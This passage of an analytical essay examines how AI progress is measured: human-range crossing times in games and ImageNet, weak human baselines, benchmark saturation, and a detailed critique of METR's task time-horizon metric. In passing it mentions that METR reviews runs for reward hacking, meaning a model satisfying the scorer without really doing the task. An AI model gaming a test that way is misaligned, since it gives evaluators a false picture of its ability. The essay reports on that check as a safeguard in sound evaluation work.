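The early dates for games are mostly educated guesses. For draughts (checkers), AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers beginner-level play partly from a jump in IBM's share price after the company showed its program to shareholders. The end date is also debatable, because the program Chinook took the title from the champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994 without ever winning a match against him. They had drawn six games when he withdrew with pancreatic cancer.

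Early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on estimates of their strength from a Go wiki and from David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs. The date when AI passed the best human players is much clearer. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and a version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

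*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that programs took 20 years to go from beginner to a high professional level at StarCraft, a video game of fast-moving battles. That level is below the best human, since the final opponent, MaNa, placed about 13th on the 2018 professional circuit. The beginner date rests on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and the 20 years start with the original game and end with its sequel. The result also depends on how fast the program may issue commands. Part of the skill for people is dividing their limited attention, and a program that can act faster than any hand avoids some of that difficulty.

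The medical case hardly covers the range from beginner to best human. Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. According to Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, ophthalmologists on average catch 82% of diseased cases (sensitivity) and clear 95% of healthy ones (specificity). A 1996 program had 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, and Google's 2016 program had 97.5% and 93.4%. The 1996 program already beat the average doctor on sensitivity, and Google's, at the setting that gave these figures, was still slightly behind on specificity. Johnson describes this as about ten years of progress, though the two programs are twenty years apart.

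A strong result from one program is also little evidence of how well others perform. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans. The algorithms' sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders.

### Which humans?

ImageNet is the outlier in the table, and its three-year figure depends on the scores of five people. In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. AI Impacts needed a beginner's score, so its researchers and some friends took the test. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that they got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet passed that median in 2012.

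The trained score comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, who tested two annotators. One practised on 500 images and then made errors on 5.1% of 1,500. The other practised on 100 and made errors on 12.0% of 258. AI Impacts used the better one. Other choices give quite different crossing times:

| Human standard | Human error | When machines passed it | Years from 2012 |
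|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 12.0% | 2013 | 1 |
| First annotator | 5.1% | 2015 | 3 |
| Either annotator right (204 images) | 2.4% | 2017 | 5 |
| Best of five trained labellers, stricter scoring | 2.7% | between 2020 and 2022 | 8 to 10 |
| The same labeller, objects only | about 1% | not by 2022 | over 10 |

The last two rows begin with *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020). Five of the researchers trained for the test with a 400-page guide to the categories and help from a dog-show judge. Five guesses make it trivial to tell some categories apart, since ImageNet has only five kinds of turtle, so they changed the scoring rule to allow one guess and accept any correct label. On that rule, the best person got 97.3% and the best model of 2020 got 95.5%, with overlapping margins of error. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) found that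 newer models beat the same person overall but were still slightly behind on objects. People lose most of their points on animals, especially dog breeds.

Shankar and colleagues also tested the people and models on a second set of photographs, which several of the researchers had helped collect earlier using nearly the same procedure. Each of the five people scored within a percentage point of their first result, while the models scored 5 to 8 points lower. So a machine can match people on one test and still do worse than them on a very similar one.

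Announcements that machines had surpassed humans were premature on this evidence. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), by Kaiming He and colleagues, reported an error of 4.94% and claimed the first published result to surpass humans on the contest, but warned that machine vision had not overtaken human vision in general. The human error of 5.1% has a sampling margin alone of about 1.1 points either way, so a lead of 0.16 points does not show that the model was better. Shankar's five labellers were 3 to 9% better than the models of early 2015.

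### Only finished crossings

These studies grew out of a question from AI Impacts about "intellectual skills where machines have surpassed humans", quoted in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that extends the studies and supplies the poker dates. The studies therefore leave out skills that machines haven't mastered, however long people have worked on them. For example, the project rates robots below people at handling physical objects, except in specific tasks, so there is no date yet for when robots overtook people.

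This filter also distorts the trend over time. A 2020 survey could include a task that researchers took up in 1957 if the crossing took 63 years or less, but one they took up in 2010 only if it took ten years or less. Recent tasks in such a survey would have short crossings even if progress had not sped up.

Inconsistent labels add to the confusion. The project also dates the crossing of the human range on ImageNet, but it calls the annotator with a 5.1% error rate "average" and puts superhuman performance in 2017, at half that error rate. AI Impacts treats the same annotator as the top of its human range.

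These cases vary too much to support a general rule about how long machines take to cross the human range. The median of the seven is 20 years, but chess took 2.5 times as long and ImageNet took just over a seventh as long. The board games took three decades or more, which is evidence against the idea that a machine at beginner level must be about to overtake everyone. But anyone who used them to forecast decades for image recognition would have been badly wrong, even by the stricter standard, which gives 8 to 10 years.

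### Charts that put every test on one scale

A popular kind of chart shows many benchmarks at once by setting the first machine score at 0% and the human score at 100%. Every other score then becomes

100 × (score − first score) / (human score − first score).

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) drew such a chart in *Dynabench* with the two points at −1 and 0, which changes only the labels. They concluded that machines used to take decades to reach human scores and now take a few years on newer tests.

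Both fixed points are partly accidents. The first score depends on who tried the test first, and when. The human score depends on the annotators. The ImageNet results show how much this matters, using the winning errors from Russakovsky and colleagues and, for 2015 and 2017, from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026):

| Year | Winning error | Position if 5.1% error = 100% | Position if 12.0% error = 100% | Points gained per year | Fall in error per year |
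|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 0% | 0% | | |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 51% | 73% | 5.9 | 24% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 93% | 133% | 4.9 | 36% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 107% | 152% | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 112% | 160% | 0.7 | 21% |

Measured against the first annotator, the machines of 2014 had not quite reached the human score. Measured against the second, they had passed it by a third of the distance between the first machine's score and the human score. A line on such a chart may also be steep just because the first machine started close to the human score, so slopes can't be compared across tests.

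### Why scores flatten near the top

Measured in percentage points, progress on ImageNet slowed to about a ninth of its early pace. It had to slow, because only 3.57 points remained to gain after 2015. The share of errors removed each year, however, rose from 24% to 47% before falling to 21%. On average, the error halved about every 23 months. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the error follows a fairly straight line with a dip towards the end.

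Even the dip may come from flaws in the test. Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels on about 0.3% of the images, and attributed about a quarter of one program's errors to pictures with several objects in them, any of which might be the official answer. If no honest method could get below a 1% error rate, the avoidable part of the error rate fell by 25% a year in 2010–12 and by 30% a year in 2015–17, so progress was no slower in the later period than at the start.

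Neither scale suits every purpose. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy is a gain of nine percentage points, or a tenfold cut in errors. For sorting holiday photographs, the nine-point gain may describe the improvement better. But if a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and errors are independent, the same improvement at each step raises the chance of finishing from 12% to 82%.

Chess never shows this flattening, because Elo ratings have no known upper limit. Scores on some tests flatten well below the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calculates a saturation index from the gap between the leading models, relative to the statistical uncertainty in their scores. The published values fit the formula e^(−R²), where R is that relative gap, so the index is near 1 when the leaders are indistinguishable. LiveBench had an index of 0.99, even though scores were only about 79%. Humanity's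 Last Exam, where 11.4 points separated the leaders, had an index of 0.22. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that scores on some tests plateaued for a long time and then rose in a burst.

### What has counted as superhuman?

Language tests led to many claims of superhuman performance before chatbots became common. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how test makers had measured human performance. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six. But on most tasks the human score came from 100 questions, while the systems answered the full test.

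On yes-or-no questions about a passage, people scored 89.0% and the best system scored 92.4%. The human score is based on 100 questions, which gives it a 95% margin of error of about six points either way, so the system's lead could be chance. Some leads were larger, such as 7.8 points on a reading task. The human annotators' pay for that task is unknown. On another task it averaged $3.60 an hour, which is unlikely to have encouraged careful work.

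The answer keys had mistakes too. For a question about what affects an object's motion, the key listed "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as wrong. A program can learn a test's quirks from thousands of training examples, but a sensible person gets such a question wrong. ChatGPT, which had no special training for these tasks, scored below people on all five tasks for which Declerck and colleagues report its results. They do not claim that people were better, because nobody had run a fair comparison.

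Kiela and colleagues have more direct evidence that high scores didn't carry over. Models could score over 90% on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but no more than 50% on questions that people had written to fool earlier models. Guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%.

In *Position*, a paper arguing for better standards, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and judged existing methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and machines reliably. If the annotators who set a baseline are careless or unpractised, machines look superhuman too early. Exceptional annotators can have the opposite effect, which is one reason to publish the full range of human scores.

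### Do shorter benchmark lifetimes mean faster progress?

ImageNet's main contest lasted from 2010 to 2017. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, lasted about a year, although its makers had said the methods of the time could not solve it.

More recent tests, meant to be much harder, have not lasted long either. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The second score comes from a revised set, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), which has 43 problems after a review that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty answers may have hidden some early successes, but they are unlikely to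 explain most of the rise.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. People can solve all of them, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. By its figures for 2026, the best model scored 0.5% at the launch in March, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes the task to the model and manages its memory. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the 33-point gain between the July and September models. The 62.7% score is the one comparable with the earlier results, and it is still a large gain, 62 points in six months.

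But a test can be short-lived even when progress is steady. Suppose chess programs gain 43 Elo points a year and the benchmark is a series of games against one fixed opponent. Going from 5% to 95% of the points takes a gain of 1,023 Elo, or 24 years. If the opponents are instead spread evenly over the human range, from 800 to 2882 Elo, the same programs need to gain about 2,150, which takes 50 years. The second test lasts twice as long only because its opponents vary more in strength.

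Modern benchmark makers tend to do the reverse and choose questions that are all just beyond current models. Scores on such a benchmark start near zero and rise quickly once models reach the level the questions require. Choosing questions because a particular model fails them adds another artificial rise, since an equally good model with different weaknesses will get some of them right.

Progress has probably sped up as well, at least on tests like these, because no system in 2015 could attempt research mathematics. The lifetimes can't show by how much. To measure the speedup, researchers need tests wide enough to last for many generations of models, or a unit that applies across tests, such as the time a skilled person needs for the task.

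## What does the length of tasks that AI completes tell us?

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate (unless another rate is given), measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of the results soon became a standard reference in arguments about the pace of AI. The measure puts GPT-2, which could do tasks that take people two seconds, on the same scale as models that can do a day's work. On METR's own software tasks, the time horizon tracks models' ability closely. The length in hours is much less exact, because it depends on whom METR timed and which tasks it chose. In some other fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed.

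### From a task to a point on the chart

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a programmer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute one is to write a script that converts data from one format to another. The other seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. A program scores every answer. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*.

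METR also had to find out how long each task takes a person. For the longer tasks, it hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years' experience. They received the same instructions as the AI models, had their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations, multiplying the n durations together and taking the nth root. If three people need 20, 60 and 180 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is about 87. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because it predicts the models' success better. Where METR has no usable timing, it uses an expert's estimate.

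On the research problems, people instead had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, and a model passes if it matches the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times in the original study and six in METR's more recent procedure. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring program without really doing the task.

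The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. The logarithm on the left is natural. α is the logarithm of the model's odds on a one-minute task, since log₂(t) is then zero. The logarithm of the odds falls by β each time the task length doubles.

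Suppose the fit for an imaginary model gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are one to one and their natural logarithm is zero, so log₂(t) = 4.2/0.6 = 7, and the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At an 80% chance, the odds are four to one and their natural logarithm is 1.386, so log₂(t) = (4.2 − 1.386)/0.6 = 4.69, and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. On the same curve, the model has a 98.5% chance of completing a one-minute task, 66% for a one-hour task and 24% for an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested.

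Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The date isn't used to fit the curve, so the formula doesn't force the points to rise steadily over time. METR estimates the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve.

### What a two-hour horizon means

The time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes people, though people often mistake it for how long the model can work on its own. METR's page tracking these measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours. A model that runs unattended for a day may have a horizon of any length.

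A large number of small tasks doesn't count as a long task either. METR would classify a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its longer tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The 50% is also an average across tasks, rather than the chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes on the older set of tasks. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

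Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result 83% of the time. If each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve, the figure would be about 60%. So the horizon mostly describes how many tasks of a given length a model can do, and retrying a failed task usually won't help.

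### From 3.5 minutes to 16 hours

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | |
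| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The horizon grew at least 270-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview. This total does not show how the doubling time varied over that period or whether growth is speeding up.

The values for individual models are less certain than the overall rise. When METR moved to the larger set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The software that runs the models also matters. On the older set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with METR's own system and 164 minutes with its replacement, although the confidence intervals overlap widely.

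Kwa and colleagues expected this sort of instability. They have more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single value, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together. This is a good defence of the chart as a record of progress, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular model can do four hours of work.

In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalized large values of β and so made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty had inflated the horizon. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier language models less (Alexander Barry, METR, 2026). The table's figures for Opus 4.5 and older models are from January and do not include the correction.

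### Why the scale gives out at about 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. It had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none over 30 hours. METR (2026) had already called the enlarged set "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February.

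With so few hard tasks, the fitted horizon of a strong model depends on assumptions that hardly matter for weaker models. The research note gives an example using Opus 4.6, the best model METR had measured at the time. Barry changed the record so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this record is strictly better than the real one, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The real model had failed a few trivial tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

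Barry tried other curves that are less sensitive to odd failures. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The standard curve with a single slope (β) shared by all models was the most accurate on tasks withheld from the fitting, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise.

A handful of tasks can also have a big effect on the measured horizon. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to just over seven. Most of this drop comes from four research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% of its attempts at one and in every attempt at the other three, while its predecessor's success rates on the four were between zero and 50%. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate, although they look suspicious for tasks with published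 solutions. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR noted that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this type of optimisation problem in general.

Barry thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and that most reasonable changes to the analysis give results within the published intervals. For a model estimated at 12 hours, those intervals are wide enough to be consistent with quite different conclusions about what it can do.

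### Whose hours are they?

The chart is meant to measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person, but METR has no usable timing for many of them. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 human times are experts' estimates, used either because too few people succeeded or because METR judged the timings invalid. In the original study, all the estimates were for tasks in the collection that ranges from one minute to 30 hours. If the very short tasks all still have timings, about 40% of the remaining times are estimates. Estimates are most common for the long tasks, which matter most for new models. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

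Both the timings and the estimates of task length are rough. Barry compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and concluded that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length. For estimates, the factor is about four. When measurements are this noisy, the largest ones tend to be too high, because tasks often rank among the longest partly due to upward errors. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than their labels indicate, and the estimated horizons of the best models are probably too high.

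To estimate how much this matters, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, recorded how much the horizons rose, and projected the relationship back to zero error. The result suggests that removing the error would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. As a cruder check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers recent horizons by only 10 to 15%, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't explain most of the long horizons.

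The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. METR's contractors start each task without any background, whereas most professionals work on projects they know. Kwa and colleagues gave several real problems from METR's own software to both contractors and the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' success rates were about what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need only 20 minutes, which is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to use the model for that employee's work.

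Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. Often fewer than half of the people who tried the longest tasks succeeded, and those who did may have been faster or luckier than the others. Kwa and colleagues think this made the time labels on some long tasks too short, which would make the models look worse than they are.

Kwa and colleagues also used the same procedure to estimate a time horizon for the people who attempted the tasks. The result was about an hour and a half, although one might expect about eight hours, since METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Taken at face value, this means o3 had already overtaken METR's professionals in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues reject that reading because the payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly, or for giving up and moving on to a task where they expected to earn more. This seems a fair explanation for some of the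 gap. It also means that nobody knows how often a motivated professional would succeed at the eight-hour tasks, so a model's 50% success rate can't be properly compared with a human one.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

For most of 2025, the leading models had horizons between one and four hours. The pseudonymous blogger shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at around 60% of tasks between one and two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the estimate. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking. If so, the failures reflected Anthropic's policy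 rather than the length of the tasks.

The task topics are public, so a developer could train on similar tasks and raise its score. Shash42 does not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. But developers have commercial reasons to train on programming and machine-learning problems, and the chart mostly measures those skills. Progress on the chart may well be faster than progress on work that developers have not targeted.

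Shash42's last objection is that the horizon may add little to an ordinary score. Using only each model's overall success rate, the distribution of task lengths and a fixed slope, shash42 reproduced the same steady growth. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the exponential trend doesn't come from the choice of curve, and showed that it also appears with a deliberately crude straight-line fit. The employee thinks the trend arises because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of the time they take humans, while the models' raw scores improve at a roughly constant rate.

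The reply answers the objection that the curve produces the trend, but it also shows how much converting scores to hours magnifies small differences. One commenter gives raw success rates of 66% for o3 and 75% for Opus 4.5. In METR's original version, their time horizons were 94 and 289 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore scored nine percentage points higher but had a horizon about three times as long, and which figure better describes the improvement depends on how far one accepts human time as the scale.

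Other commenters tested whether the time a task takes humans predicts how well models do on it. Across all the tasks in the original study, human time explains 83% of the variation in average success. Without the tasks that take seconds, it explains about half. One of the paper's authors replied that narrowing the range of task lengths always lowers this figure. If every task took 47 minutes, human time would explain nothing, however good a measure it was. The slope was almost the same with and without the short tasks, which supports the author. But the lower figure is the relevant one for current models, because they rarely fail the tasks that take seconds.

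### Is every tenfold increase the same size?

The standard curve assumes that each doubling in task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, checked this with METR's 228 tasks and found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Below and above that range, difficulty rises more or less as METR assumes.

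They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

The function f converts human time to difficulty for AI. It can take any shape that fits the data as long as it never decreases, and it is the same for every model. A more elaborate version uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. Each task then has its own difficulty, which may be higher or lower than expected from its length, and similar tasks may share part of that difference.

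To test whether the flexible curve was better, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the groups of similar tasks, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the results on the tasks they had set aside. Both of their versions predicted the results better than the standard curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures of accuracy, though for most individual models the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. The gain comes mainly from models of GPT-4's generation, whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same.

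The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can therefore reflect different amounts of improvement. A model whose true horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has improved only slightly, because the 30-minute tasks are barely harder for it than the three-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger improvement.

Difficulty may stop rising there because much of the time people take is overhead. In recordings that METR studied of tasks lasting five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If much of the difference between a five-minute task and a 15-minute one is reading time, there is no reason the second should be harder for a language model. METR timed the very short tasks with a separate system that left out most of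 this overhead, which could be why the problem doesn't extend to them.

Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score, α, which isn't in units of time. When they stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's scale, the result was almost identical to METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR's horizons match these ability scores more closely than they match Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons.

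The match makes sense because METR estimates each horizon from a model's results on all the tasks, from one second to 30 hours, and the flat region is a small part of that range. The straight line therefore ranks and spaces the models about correctly. The error comes from using that line to convert ability to minutes, because the line is wrong between two and 30 minutes. In that band, a small gain in ability would raise the true horizon sharply, but METR's line shows a gradual rise.

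The height of a point on METR's chart is probably a good measure of general ability at its software tasks, and equal steps upwards are roughly equal gains in that ability. The axis label, "time horizon", is less trustworthy. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that anyone who thinks the relationship is curved should call the plotted quantity an ability score rather than a time horizon.

They list five conditions for construct validity, which is whether a number measures what it is taken to measure. They examine only two of these, whether human time predicts difficulty and whether it does so equally well everywhere. They assume the other three for the sake of argument, including that the tasks represent real work and that human time means the same thing from one task to the next.

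### Does it work outside software?

Other critics dispute those assumptions. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that time is a poor unit for comparing the difficulty of different tasks. Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to call the voyage three fifths as hard. The essay also objects that all of METR's tasks have precise goals that a program can check. Developers can train on such problems directly, so AI improves most readily on the tasks that are easiest to test.

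One of the paper's authors answered by pointing to its checks on realism. Kwa and colleagues had rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the task or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is decent evidence that the trend isn't confined to the tidiest problems. But even the messiest tasks were software tasks with automatic scoring, so the check can't show what happens when nobody can write down the goal in advance. METR's later work found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

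Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap between the chart and real work is widening. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he reports that the length of internal OpenAI tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend predict. OpenAI's data covers whatever tasks people chose to give to AI, so it isn't a controlled test either, but it does include the unclear goals and missing information that METR's tasks mostly lack.

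In a 2025 study by Kwa and Cheng, METR also found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the software figure can't be used for tasks in general.

The measure may not work for some tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Kwa and Cheng found only a weak relationship between how long video-understanding tasks take people and whether AI succeeds at them, and concluded that the horizon was not a sound measure there. Mertens and colleagues used thousands of evaluations by workers and reported in 2026 that the time people need also predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

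A weak relationship between task length and success makes the horizon less meaningful as well as less precise. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon, and β is 0.1 instead of the 0.6 in the earlier example. Its success rate then falls so slowly with length that its 80% horizon is half a second. Raising its success on two-hour tasks from 50% to 55% would quadruple its 50% horizon, whereas with a β of 0.6 the horizon would grow by about a quarter. The formula would still give horizons in hours, and these could grow impressively from year to year, but we could infer almost nothing from them about which tasks the model can do.

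Progress in those fields may still be measurable. Tasks may form a consistent order from easy to hard for AI, and some other property might predict that order better than the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian mention robotics as a field where another measure may well be best.

### Longer tasks and less certain answers

METR needs longer tasks to measure newer models, and timing people on them takes many hours. The original study used 2,529 hours of human work. Timing three people on each of 30 40-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours, even if everyone succeeded. METR can ask experts to estimate the lengths instead, but this would add more of the noise that Barry described. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship between time and difficulty may not stay linear past 30 hours, and that a straight-line fit would miss another flat or steep stretch there.

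On 20 November 2026, METR released new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title summarises the finding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially.

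Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its employees considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evidently, a model can have a long time horizon on checkable software tasks and still be of little help in designing tests. Two kinds of task are a small sample, and a few researchers' opinions are a looser standard than a program that checks answers, but METR's staff are well placed to judge because designing good tests is a large part of their work.

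## Is AI progress exponential, accelerating or levelling off?

AI progress sped up around 2024 on the two broadest measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, and neither has shown it levelling off since. It is less clear whether progress is still speeding up. Estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from three months to more than six, depending on which years of data the forecaster uses, and curves that lead to very different forecasts fit the existing data about equally well.

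### Choosing the years

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought growth might have quickened in 2024. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three periods, using both its original tasks and the enlarged set:

| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged set | 95% interval, enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set |
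|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | | 17-fold |

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the top row uses their old values in both columns.

Much of the difference between the bottom two rows comes from one slow stretch, which a trend line starting in 2023 includes and one starting in 2024 mostly leaves out. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to five or six minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, less than one doubling in 14 months. Over the next 18 months it doubled about six more times, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5.

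Most later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. They generally cover a longer period than the 89-day estimate, so the difference isn't a slowdown. A reanalysis of METR's enlarged set, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, finds a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), the same as METR's 131 days. Newsroom America attributes a four-month figure to METR's original chart, but that also seems to be the rate since 2023, because the original paper reported seven months.

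The most recent figure comes third-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information's account of METR's November 2026 update. According to that account, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and models such as GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take people about a work week. This doubling time, about 110 days, is within METR's interval for growth since 2023, so it is poor evidence of either a speed-up or a slowdown.

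A single model's result is also weak evidence of acceleration. Many people thought progress was accelerating when Opus 4.6 reached a 12-hour time horizon, twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Had growth merely continued at its rate since 2023, the leading model's horizon would have risen from six hours to about eight in those two months, which is well inside that interval.

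### A second measure, built from many tests

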